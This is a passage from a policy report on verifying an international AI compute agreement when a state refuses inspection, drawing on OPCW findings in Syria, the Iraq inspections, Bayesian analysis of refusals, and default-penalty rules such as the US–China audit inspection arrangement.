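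A verifier would be in a much stronger position if it had counted the chips before its inspectors left. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if an agreement tracks every new chip, the verifier needs to search for hidden ones only at the start. After an expulsion, it could then concentrate on new supplies and on chips that leave declared sites. The table shows what a verifier could establish from outside without help from earlier inspections.

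| What the verifier wants to know | Can outside evidence establish it alone? |
| --- | --- |
| Has the host state built a large data centre that it did not report? | Usually, if the site uses more than about 10 MW and nobody has tried to hide it |
| How many imported chips does it have? | Roughly, with a large uncertainty from smuggling |
| How many chips has it made itself? | Only as a loose estimate, which will matter more as production grows |
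| Is every chip accounted for? | No |
| Could a known site have exceeded the compute limit? | Often, from its estimated capacity and the time available |
| Did the site actually exceed the limit? | No, unless intelligence agencies obtain records or a witness |
| What can a released open-weight model do? | Yes, for the abilities that testers measure |
| Did the developer train that model within the rules? | No |
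| What can the state's unreleased models do? | No, unless someone leaks or steals them |

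## How accurate findings made without entry were in Syria

Investigators who work from outside a country rarely learn whether they were right, but in Syria they are starting to find out. The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, reached many of its conclusions from abroad because Bashar al-Assad's government obstructed it for more than a decade. After Assad fled in December 2024, the new government let the inspectors in.

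The OPCW did much better at establishing who carried out particular chemical attacks than at establishing whether Syria had declared its whole chemical weapons programme.

### The 2013 declaration

In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. Under pressure from Russia and the United States, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the next month to avoid Western airstrikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which left the country in 2014 to be destroyed. The OPCW has also verified that all 27 production facilities Syria declared were destroyed.

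Inspectors kept finding things that Syria's declaration did not explain, and Syria had amended it 17 times by 2021. One early amendment added a facility for making ricin, a poison from castor beans. So many amendments suggest that the government admitted only what inspectors were about to discover, although any one of them could have been an honest correction.

The OPCW listed the discrepancies as "outstanding issues". By May 2026 it had recorded 26 and resolved seven, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. The OPCW therefore reported for 12 years that it could not consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete. It could not locate any hidden weapons or prove that Syria still had them.

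### How investigators lost access

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission investigates whether chemical weapons have been used. On 27 May 2014, a bomb hit the lead vehicle of its convoy on the way to the town of Kafr Zeita, and gunmen briefly held some of the team. The convoy was entering rebel-held territory, and nobody has publicly established who attacked it. The mission instead interviewed 37 witnesses outside Syria and concluded with high confidence that chlorine had been used as a weapon in Kafr Zeita and two other places.

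A chemical attack killed dozens of people in Douma, near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. OPCW investigators reached Damascus a week later, by which time government forces had taken over Douma. Gunfire interrupted a UN security team's visit to the town, and the investigators did not enter until 21 April. Western governments accused Syria and Russia of using the two weeks to tamper with evidence, which both denied.

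From 2021 Syria refused a visa to one expert on the team checking its declaration, much as Iran later rejected the IAEA's enrichment specialists. The next round of consultations with Syria stalled for well over a year, and no other member state used its right to demand a challenge inspection.

The government could also influence which attacks investigators examined at first hand by choosing when to invite them. In August 2016 it asked the Fact-Finding Mission to examine a reported gas attack in Aleppo, and inspectors visited Syria twice to do so, according to the OPCW (2016).

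### Reconstructing the attack on Kafr Zeita

The Fact-Finding Mission had no mandate to name attackers. A Joint Investigative Mechanism of the OPCW and the UN had that job from 2015 until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018, the OPCW's members voted to create the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT). Assad's government never let the IIT into Syria.

After reports of chlorine attacks in Idlib province in 2015, the Fact-Finding Mission documented 17 incidents through interviews, without collecting its own samples. From this evidence, it concluded that the attackers had probably used a toxic chemical as a weapon, but it could not firmly identify the chemical, according to Arms Control Law's *Investigation of alleged chlorine attacks in the Idlib Governorate (Syria)* (2015).

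The IIT's work on a later attack on Kafr Zeita shows how much more investigators could learn from a physical object. On the evening of 1 October 2016, people near a hospital in a valley outside the town noticed a smell like chlorine cleaning products and began to cough and struggle for breath. Nobody died. Early reports described two gas cylinders, according to the OPCW (2022), and the Fact-Finding Mission obtained one of them. It concluded in January 2022 that somebody had used the cylinder as a weapon, and the IIT then had to find out who had done so.

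The cylinder had been in OPCW storage since April 2017. Before that it had spent six months in a war zone, so the OPCW did not fully control its *chain of custody*, the record of who had held it. Investigators used photographs from the day after the attack to compare the stored cylinder with the one at the scene. Laboratories examined the cylinder's paint, brass valve and internal corrosion for signs that it had released chlorine.

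The IIT also had to consider whether somebody had put an old cylinder there to incriminate the government. The OPCW (2026) describes how the team tested this possibility:

1. The cylinder's nose bulged outwards. A ballistics expert judged that liquid chlorine had pressed against it in a high-speed impact, and that faking the damage would have been extremely difficult. Simulations gave a speed of about 120 metres a second.
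2. There were no tall buildings nearby from which to drop it. A metal cradle around the cylinder also made it too large for an improvised cannon.
3. A second expert ran more than 40,000 simulations of drops from aircraft. The damage fitted a slow helicopter above 800 metres, a fast helicopter above 550 metres, or a plane flying at no more than 150 metres.
4. The cradle's steel straps were too weak to hang reliably under an aircraft in flight. This pointed to a crew pushing the cylinder out of a helicopter's cargo bay.

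Witnesses helped the team identify the helicopter. They included *spotters*, local people who tracked military flights and warned others of attacks. The IIT assessed 53 witness statements and more than 15,600 files. It concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter from Hama airbase, under the control of an elite unit called the Tiger Forces, had dropped at least one cylinder.

The IIT required "reasonable grounds" to believe a conclusion, a standard that is common in international fact-finding but lower than the one for a criminal conviction. The team was not a court and could not compel anyone to give evidence. It also avoided contacting witnesses when doing so might endanger them, so some people with relevant information probably never spoke to it.

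The IIT had some help from inside Syria in making the finding. In September 2025 the new government gave it documents about the attack, the first time Syria had cooperated with one of its investigations. But the team never visited Kafr Zeita, partly because of security and logistics, and partly because it judged that a visit nine years after the attack would probably add little.

### Whom investigators blamed

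The table lists the attacks for which the Joint Investigative Mechanism or the IIT named a perpetrator.

| Attack | Chemical | Perpetrator named | Investigators and year of finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talmenes, April 2014 | Chlorine | Syrian government forces | Joint mechanism, 2016 |
| Sarmin and Qmenas, March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian government forces | Joint mechanism, 2016 |
| Marea, August 2015 | Mustard agent | Islamic State | Joint mechanism, 2016 |
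| Marea, September 2015 | Mustard agent | Islamic State | IIT, 2024 |
| Umm Hawsh, September 2016 | Mustard agent | Islamic State | Joint mechanism, 2017 |
| Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian government forces | IIT, 2026 |
| Ltamenah, three attacks in March 2017 | Sarin twice, chlorine once | Syrian government forces | IIT, 2020 |
| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | Sarin | Syrian government forces | Joint mechanism, 2017 |
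| Saraqib, February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian government forces | IIT, 2021 |
| Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian government forces | IIT, 2023 |

When the IIT chose which reported attacks to investigate, it considered how severe they were, which chemical was involved, and how much apparently reliable information already existed. Its cases are therefore not a random sample, and its record provides little evidence of how well outside investigation would work for an attack with few witnesses and no surviving munition.

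### Syrian and Russian objections

Assad's government denied ever using chemical weapons. It said rebels staged attacks to discredit it, and using chemicals in an open valley like the one at Kafr Zeita would have served no military purpose. Russia argued that the OPCW had no authority to assign blame and that investigators who relied on samples collected by others could not guarantee the chain of custody. China still holds that some of the OPCW's accountability bodies have exceeded their mandates, according to Xinhua's *China calls for early resolution of Syrian chemical weapons issue* (2026).

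The objection about samples is serious because much of the evidence came from opposition areas, through people who wanted the world to blame Assad. The OPCW responded by comparing each item with independent evidence and testing the staging theory directly. It also asked Assad's government for information to support the government's account, but received nothing concrete. A government that refuses entry has weak grounds to complain that investigators relied on other people's samples, though its refusal does not make those samples more reliable.

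The most damaging dispute, over Douma, came from inside the OPCW. In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used. Two months later an assessment leaked in which Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, suggested that the two cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Another former inspector complained that managers had removed doubts from an early draft report.

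After an internal inquiry, the OPCW replied that both men had lacked access to much of the later evidence, including analyses by outside experts, and that the evidence did not support their views. In 2023 the IIT examined the staging theory again and rejected it. It found that a government helicopter had dropped both cylinders and that chlorine from one had killed 43 people.

The OPCW's explanation is plausible, since the two inspectors had not seen the full investigation. But it would have been easier to believe if the organisation had published Henderson's assessment with a technical reply before somebody leaked it. Prompt entry would also have helped, because investigators could have examined the cylinders before others had two weeks to move them.

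### What inspectors have found since 2025

OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and the OPCW now has information that more than 100 others may have been involved. By late May 2026 it had visited more than 20 locations and judged that Syria may have been required to declare at least four of them. At one site, laboratories found traces of two chemical warfare agents in decaying buried barrels.

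The largest discovery came in May 2026, at several undeclared sites in central Syria and near the northern coast. Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 aerial bombs like those used at Ltamenah and 25 munitions like those used at Ghouta, according to Fenix Insight. The United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council the rockets were the type used at Ghouta. At the same meeting, Russia said the OPCW had long ago compromised itself and that others should verify its findings carefully.

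Syria added 42 of the bombs to its declaration, and the OPCW verified their destruction in August. The organisation had not verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). In early November a team identified what it believes is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

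The new government has also handed over about 100,000 documents, as Jeles (2026) reports in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*. The OPCW is using documents, interviews and samples to reassess the whole programme, including a complete inventory of its sites, equipment and munitions, in effect building the baseline it could not establish in 2013.

Access has not solved every problem. Inspectors learned in early 2026 that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. In March the OPCW's staff left Syria because of the regional war, and teams did not return to the suspected sites until May. Israel had bombed some chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall, which may have destroyed evidence as well as weapons. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Mohamad Katoub,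 the new government's ambassador to the OPCW, doubts that Syria will ever have a "100-percent accurate declaration".

### Which earlier findings held up

The discoveries confirm that the OPCW was right to distrust the declaration, but also show how little it could establish from outside. Its inspectors had suspected hidden munitions for years, but found this cache only after the government that hid it had fallen. The count of more than 100 suspected locations is still uncertain, because some may have no connection to chemical weapons and others may be missing from the list.

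Access has also strengthened the sarin attributions. For Ltamenah, the IIT had used bomb fragments and chemical analysis to identify a type of government bomb. Inspectors have now seen similar bombs at undeclared Syrian sites. Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* reports that they also found sarin ingredients, along with hexamine, a stabiliser that investigators had linked to the sarin used at Ghouta and Ltamenah. This is strong evidence that Assad's forces had the means to carry out those attacks, but it does not independently show who dropped a particular bomb on a particular day. The new government's interest in blaming the old one is also a reason to rely more on the OPCW's checks than on Damascus's statements.

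The bombs and rockets are much weaker evidence about the chlorine attacks. Chlorine cylinders are ordinary industrial objects, so finding more of them in government stores would prove little. At Kafr Zeita, the IIT's conclusion agreed with the Fact-Finding Mission's earlier finding that chlorine had been used as a weapon, but both relied on the same cylinder. The OPCW's May 2026 progress report contains no new evidence on Douma.

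No publicly reported discovery since Assad's fall has overturned an attribution. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because inspectors have concentrated on storage and production sites and have not returned to most of the places that were attacked. Syria's declaration also remains incomplete. In May 2026 the OPCW still listed 19 unresolved issues. In July it restored the voting rights it had suspended in 2021, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

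### Visible events and hidden computers

Investigators of an attack have a time, a place and usually some witnesses, so they can check which of a few possible attackers had the right aircraft nearby. To prove that a declaration is complete, however, they have to rule out hidden weapons everywhere in the country. Finding 54 bombs shows that a declaration omitting them was incomplete, but not whether more are hidden.

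The same difference would arise in verifying an AI agreement. Suppose a state declares 20,000 chips, and hospitals' computers abroad are then attacked by an AI system that the state denies having. Without entering the state, investigators might build a good case about who was responsible by examining the victims' computers, tracing the servers the attacker used and comparing the system's behaviour with that of known models. But even if they identified the attacker correctly, they would not know whether the state had 20,000 chips or 25,000. If the hidden chips were only training a model, there might be no attack to investigate.

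The comparison with Syria probably overstates what AI verifiers could find, because computation leaves no chemical residue for inspectors to sample years later. Purchase records, electricity bills and former employees may survive, so Syria's documents are a better guide than its barrels to what an AI verifier could recover.

Syria's government did not control many of the places it attacked, so doctors and rescue workers there could collect remains, film the victims and pass evidence to investigators. Many witnesses later left the country. By contrast, a state that trained a forbidden model in its own data centre would control the building, the staff and the border.

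Investigators in Syria could also take years to reach a conclusion. The Joint Investigative Mechanism needed about six months for Khan Shaykhun, and the OPCW did not name those responsible for the Kafr Zeita attack until more than nine years later. A developer could finish a large training run in less time than either investigation took.

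## Deciding what a refusal proves

When a state shuts inspectors out, other governments have to decide how strongly the refusal suggests a violation. A refusal doesn't prove that the state is hiding something, although a common argument is that a state with nothing to hide would let inspectors in. American officials reasoned this way about Iraq before the 2003 invasion and wrongly concluded that it was hiding stockpiles of banned weapons.

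### Why silence can give a state away

The argument has a respectable basis in economics. Suppose ten states have 0, 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 9,000 undeclared AI chips. Each can prove its own number at no cost, and none can fake the proof. Outsiders assume that a silent state has the average number, 4,500.

Silence makes the five states with 4,000 or fewer look worse than they are, so they open their records. The states still silent have an average of 7,000, so those with 5,000 and 6,000 now gain by opening too. The states with 7,000 and then 8,000 follow for the same reason. Only the state with 9,000 stays silent, and others can infer that it has 9,000. Economists call this *unravelling*. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) cites a 1981 paper by Grossman as an example of a model in which it happens.

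Real inspections rarely meet the conditions for unravelling. Opening up must reveal only the number of chips, but inspectors see much else. The state must be able to prove its innocence, but it can't show inspectors that there are no hidden chips anywhere in the country. It must also benefit from proving its innocence, which is doubtful if a rival would keep its sanctions or attack anyway.

### A worked example

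Bayes' rule gives the chance of a violation after a refusal:

P(violation | refusal) = P(refusal | violation) × P(violation) ÷ P(refusal)

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose 100 of 1,000 states are violating an agreement. The verifier asks to inspect all 1,000, and 90 of the violators refuse. How strongly a refusal suggests a violation depends on how many of the 900 compliant states also refuse.

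| | If 30% of compliant states refuse | If 5% of compliant states refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violators that refuse | 90 | 90 |
| Compliant states that refuse | 270 | 45 |
| Chance that a refusing state is a violator | 90 ÷ 360 = 25% | 90 ÷ 135 = about 67% |
| Chance that a state admitting inspectors is a violator | 10 ÷ 640 = 1.6% | 10 ÷ 865 = 1.2% |

If 30% of compliant states refuse, a refusal more than doubles the estimated probability of a violation, but three out of four refusing states are still compliant. A refusal would be stronger evidence if fewer compliant states refused, even if violators behaved the same way, so a verifier can learn more from refusals by removing compliant states' reasons for refusing.

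Repeated refusals are stronger evidence than a single refusal only to the extent that they are independent. In the 30% case, a violator is three times as likely to refuse as a compliant state, so three independent refusals would raise the chance of a violation from 10% to 75%. But a state protecting the same military secret each time would refuse all three requests, so the later refusals would add almost nothing.

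The verifier's starting estimate also matters. If it was already 80% sure of a violation, one refusal in the 30% case would make it 92% sure, so a refusal can look like proof to people who were already nearly convinced.

### Innocent reasons to refuse

Inspectors who come to check one thing also see others. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this problem with one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. In each period, an attempt to arm is discovered with probability λ + τ(1 − λ), where λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds and so becomes known to everyone, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. If λ is 10% and τ is 50%, the probability of discovery is 55%. The deal deters cheating only if this probability, multiplied by what the state would lose if the deal collapsed, is at least as large as the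 state's expected gain from arming.

More openness raises τ, but it also tells the monitoring state more about the other's defences. Beyond some point, the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this the *transparency–security trade-off*. An agreement that needs inspections is possible only if some level of openness both deters cheating and is safe. If no level does both, even a state that would keep its promises has good reason to refuse inspection.

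In the early 1930s, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. If inspectors had revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", France might have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it. Half a century later, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile facilities, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory.

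A state may also refuse inspections because it fears that inspectors' reports will help an enemy choose what to attack, as Iranian lawmakers have alleged. Or it may expect punishment whatever it does. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) argues that strong states' threats often fail because the states they threaten expect to be punished even if they comply.

Some states want outsiders to be unsure what they have. Baliga and Sjöström model a small state that may have advanced weapons and a large state that might attack it. Some leaders of the large state would attack if they knew the small state was unarmed, but not if they thought it might be armed. An unarmed state can therefore protect itself by refusing inspections.

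An armed small state may hide its weapons because a large state might take a display as a sign that the small state's leader is reckless enough to share them with terrorists, and attack for that reason. In one outcome of the model, armed and unarmed states both stay silent, so silence doesn't expose a state as unarmed. Compulsory inspections can then backfire, because a state that can no longer bluff has more reason to acquire real weapons. A country that is behind in AI might similarly prefer its rivals to wonder what it has.

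Domestic politics can lead a state to refuse inspections even when the national interest doesn't require it. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders concluded in the mid-1980s that their military was resisting inspections mainly to conceal waste and incompetence. The leaders then dropped their long-standing opposition to inspections, and the INF Treaty followed.

The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility under the Chemical Weapons Convention if the president decides that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the United States. For a challenge inspection without consent, the government must first get a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause, so a judge might want evidence of a violation before allowing the inspection meant to look for it. The president can also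 object to individual inspectors, and the U.S. Code's *Authority to conduct inspections* bars courts from reviewing those objections.

Congress passed this law in October 1998, two months before the United States bombed Iraq for obstructing inspectors. If an AI agreement gave the president the same power to block inspections, a refusal at an American data centre would be weak evidence of a violation. China would presumably demand the same exception.

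### What Iraq was hiding

Iraq is an unusually well-documented test of the argument, because American forces captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's private meetings. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 km. It sent inspectors from the IAEA and a new body, UNSCOM, and made the lifting of sanctions depend on Iraq's cooperation.

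At first Iraq was hiding a great deal. In 1991 it secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons, along with records that could have proved it had done so. It declared only what it thought inspectors already knew. That September, Iraqis tried to stop inspectors from leaving a site with documents about nuclear weapons work. To hide the past use of a centrifuge laboratory, engineers stripped the building, removed the topsoil and built a replica without detectable traces of enriched uranium. In *Sanctions with Inspectors*, Pauly (2025) argues that Iraqi leaders came to hide their past work mainly because they feared each admission would bring more punishment.

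On 7 August 1995 Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, who had helped run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq's government did not know how much Kamil would reveal, so it admitted everything he was likely to know, including biological warheads for missiles and a rushed attempt in 1990 to build a nuclear bomb. Officials put boxes of documents in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm, then hinted to inspectors to look there.

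The CIA later judged that this had been a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face. At the time it made Iraq look worse, because inspectors now knew how much Iraq had hidden from them. Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) describes how continued denial kept the sanctions in place, but new revelations also made lifting them unlikely. Iraqi officials added to the suspicion by acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation that month, according to a Belfer Center seminar announcement, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*.

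UNSCOM next investigated how Iraq had concealed its programmes. It asked to enter Saddam's palaces and the offices of the Special Security Organisation, which had hidden weapons programmes but also guarded Saddam. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN inspectors to plant spying devices in Iraq.

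Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved palaces or security sites. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might also be worried about the regime's security.

Iraq also had little reason to expect a reward for cooperating. In 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

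In August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors. In November, under threat of attack, it promised to resume, but then reversed itself. The inspectors left on 16 December, just before American and British air strikes. Pauly says Iraq kicked them out, but in his own chronology they left before the bombing. Shortly before the break, Saddam had told colleagues that Iraq had no hidden weapons, "not even one screw".

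Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002. In January 2003 their head, Hans Blix, said that Iraq had "on the whole cooperated rather well", according to MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003). The next month the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, played the UN an intercepted order to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they appeared, and called it proof of obstruction. A later Pentagon study, described in Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, found that Powell and the intelligence agencies had misread the order, and that Iraq had been trying to cooperate by clearing away traces of old programmes.

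The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March. In May they set up the Iraq Survey Group, a team of military and intelligence specialists, to look for the weapons. The group found no stockpiles, and according to Coe and Vaynman's summary of its report, Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to restart them once sanctions ended. American forces later recovered several thousand chemical munitions left over from the 1980s. The WMD Commission, a US inquiry into the intelligence failure, concluded that the agencies were "simply wrong" and found no sign that they had distorted the evidence.

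In the terms of the worked example, the agencies started with a very high estimate and had no evidence that could lower it. According to Time's summary of the CIA's later review, analysts believed Saddam was still lying about having such weapons because he had lied about them before. Because Iraq had been so good at hiding things, they were not surprised to find no direct evidence of current programmes. If a search is just as likely to find nothing in a violating state as in an innocent one, finding nothing can't reduce suspicion. The analysts should have asked how the evidence they expected to see would differ if Iraq had disarmed.

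Researchers still disagree about Saddam's motives. Baliga and Sjöström cite an account in which Saddam refused to remove all doubt about Iraq's weapons for fear of encouraging an attack. Coe and Vaynman reply that later research found no evidence for this theory and ample evidence against it. They argue that Saddam would have had no reason to refuse inspections that did not threaten the regime's security. This claim is probably too strong, since Iraq was hiding its past programmes in 1991, long before the disputes over the palaces. Fear of spies explains the later obstruction, but fear of punishment is a better explanation for the early concealment.

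Some states that resist inspection are hiding weapons. Syria obstructed inspectors and had hidden bombs, and North Korea tested nuclear weapons after expelling inspectors, so the Iraqi case does not show that refusals are usually innocent. The inspections in Iraq were incomplete, but that did not make them a failure. A speaker in the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq*, a discussion held before the invasion, pointed out that inspectors had eliminated most of Iraq's prohibited capabilities without its full cooperation.

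### Why an AI company might refuse

A trained AI model consists of numbers called *weights*, and anyone who copies them has the model. A government that admitted inspectors could lose in an afternoon a model that cost a company billions of dollars to develop. The company's training methods are also valuable, and an engineer could memorize some of them.

Even modest monitoring reveals more than whether a state is obeying a compute limit. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that inspectors checking a training run might learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are, and which data centres do national-security work. A series of summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. The verifier could also keep the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

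Daley describes a cycle that resembles the one in Iraq. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves the verifier uncertain. The verifier then asks for more access, which makes the state more afraid of spying. Better data analysis may not break the cycle, because it also lets the verifier discover more secrets.

The verifier should therefore ask what the host state would have lost by agreeing to a particular request. The table gives rough judgements for the data centre with 20,000 chips.

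| Request | What a compliant state might fear | How strongly a refusal suggests a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count the chips and check their serial numbers | Revealing its total computing power | Strongly, if it has already declared the total |
| Install power meters | Revealing when training runs start and stop | Moderately |
| Read the training code and internal messages | Losing methods that rivals could copy | Weakly |
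| Take a copy of the weights | Losing the model | Hardly at all |
| Enter a hall used by the military | Exposing operations and weaknesses | Weakly |

By this standard, a government could easily have innocent reasons to refuse much of what whole-lab inspection requires. If AI companies already leak as many secrets as supporters of such inspection say, a company would lose less by being inspected. A refusal would then be more suspicious, but only if the companies' own governments also believed that the secrets were leaking.

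### Making innocent refusals rare

Managed access can protect secrets without ending an inspection. INF Treaty negotiators needed a way to check for banned missiles leaving a Soviet factory that also made permitted ones. The United States devised a sensor that could detect the banned missiles without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. Both governments accepted that inspectors might miss some violations, and the arrangement made a treaty possible.

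The closest AI equivalent is what *Verification for International AI Governance* calls a mutually verified data centre. Both sides would check its hardware and software, then use it to run tests on confidential material. The host state could load a model and its training records, and the verifier would receive only an agreed answer, such as whether the run stayed within the limit. Until both sides trust such a centre, a state that thinks its model's weights might leak has a reasonable excuse to refuse. The same report recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would make inspectors less likely to come across military secrets.

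Daley wants the inspected state to be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on, which Daley calls *filterability*. Iraq shows why this matters. UNSCOM set out special procedures for sensitive sites in June 1996, but Iraq kept obstructing visits. Covering equipment or limiting the number of inspectors doesn't help much if the host state thinks some of them work for an enemy's intelligence service.

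Managed access also changes how violators behave, because some will accept an inspection if they think they can deceive the inspectors. If managed access reduces refusals among the 1,000 states from 30% to 5% for compliant states and from 90% to 45% for violators, 45 of the 90 refusing states are violators. A refusing state then has a 50% chance of being a violator, lower than the 67% in the earlier example.

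The other 55 violators undergo inspection. If it catches 80% of them and never accuses an innocent state, the verifier exposes 44 violators and misses 11. Of the 866 states that pass, about 1.3% are violators. Only 90 states refuse, compared with 360 when 30% of compliant states refused, so the verifier has far fewer cases to settle by guesswork. These gains depend on the 80% detection rate. If the covers and restricted rooms hid most violations, violators would accept the inspection and use the result as proof of their innocence.

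A good inspection system should also deter some states from cheating, which makes refusals harder to interpret. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* explains that a reliable system makes suspicious evidence more trustworthy but also gives the inspecting side more reason to doubt that the other would risk a violation. If the share of violators falls from 10% to 2%, while 90% of violators and 5% of compliant states refuse inspection, the chance that a refusing state is in violation is only 27%. A verifier that treated every refusal as proof would then be wrong almost three times out of four.

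## Fixing the consequences of refusal in advance

An agreement can include a *default rule*, which sets a consequence that takes effect when a state withholds access for long enough, whether or not anyone can show a violation. The verifier then does not have to work out what a refusal proves. The host state can still keep inspectors out, but it knows the consequence beforehand.

A default penalty deters mainly because it is likely to take effect. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a host state would lose $50 billion if other governments voted for sanctions, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that they would. Its expected loss from refusing is $10 billion. If a default rule would cost it $20 billion and has a 90% chance of taking effect, the expected loss is $18 billion. A smaller but likelier penalty can therefore deter more than a larger one that depends on a vote.

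Governments already use similar rules in finance and trade.

| Rule | Trigger | Clock | Who decides | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US audit law, 2020 | A foreign authority keeps US inspectors from fully examining an audit firm | Two years in a row (originally three) | The US audit board judges access; the securities regulator bans trading | The firm's clients can no longer trade their shares in the United States |
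| US export-check policy, 2022 | A foreign government prevents a check on a buyer of American goods | 60 days, then 60 more | Commerce Department officials, then a committee of several departments | Extra paperwork for the buyer's suppliers, then a licence requirement |
| US forced-labour law, 2021 | Goods come wholly or partly from Xinjiang, or from a listed company | None; the rule applies when the goods arrive | US customs | The goods stay out unless the importer proves that no forced labour was involved |
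| World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on unfairly cheap imports | An exporter refuses access or withholds information | At least 30 days to answer a questionnaire | The importing country's trade authority | The authority sets the duty using whatever information it has |

### How American inspectors reached Chinese audit files

Accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States must open their files to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which checks the quality of their work. For years, China blocked full inspections. Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, Chinese companies faced removal from American stock exchanges if the board still could not inspect their auditors, even if nobody had shown that the companies' accounts were false.

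In August 2022 the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, reached an agreement with the Chinese authorities. Brasseur (2022), in *‘A step in the process’*, quotes Erica Williams, then the board's chair, as saying that inspectors would have access to the papers and staff of any firm they chose, "with no loopholes and no exceptions". Inspections began in Hong Kong the next month, when about 200 companies faced delisting, according to Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections*.

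The inspectors examined eight audits, including audits of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries, which China had previously put off limits. In 2023, the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four audits at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. Such a deficiency means that the auditor had not collected enough evidence to support its opinion, not necessarily that the client's accounts were wrong. Williams said that high deficiency rates were normal in a first inspection. She also credited the delisting law with securing access, and the timing supports her, since years of negotiation before the law had failed.

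As a side effect of the law, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced two weeks before the agreement that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. A host state can therefore accept a default rule and still move its most sensitive organisations outside the rule's scope. In an AI agreement, it might do its secret work on chips that the rule doesn't cover.

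Access continues, but American officials disagree about how good it is. In February 2026 Paul Atkins, the head of the US securities regulator, told senators that new board members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). In October the board's current chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior regulators in Beijing. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes the trip as the first by a head of the board. According to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026), the American side repeated that it was not lowering its inspection standards in China.

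Atkins's concern points to a weakness in any rule that punishes refusal. The host state can admit inspectors but show them very little, as Iran did in the autumn of 2025. An AI agreement would need to define access by what inspectors manage to do. It might say that they must count the chips in a named hall within ten days, with at least two specialists of their own choosing, and that anything less starts the countdown to the agreed consequences.

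### Blocked checks on exported technology

American officials visit some foreign buyers to confirm that exported goods are where they should be. These visits require the host government's cooperation, and it can block one without formally refusing. *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, mentions unanswered requests and governments that decline to schedule checks in time. The bureau made this kind of obstruction a reason for restricting the buyer.

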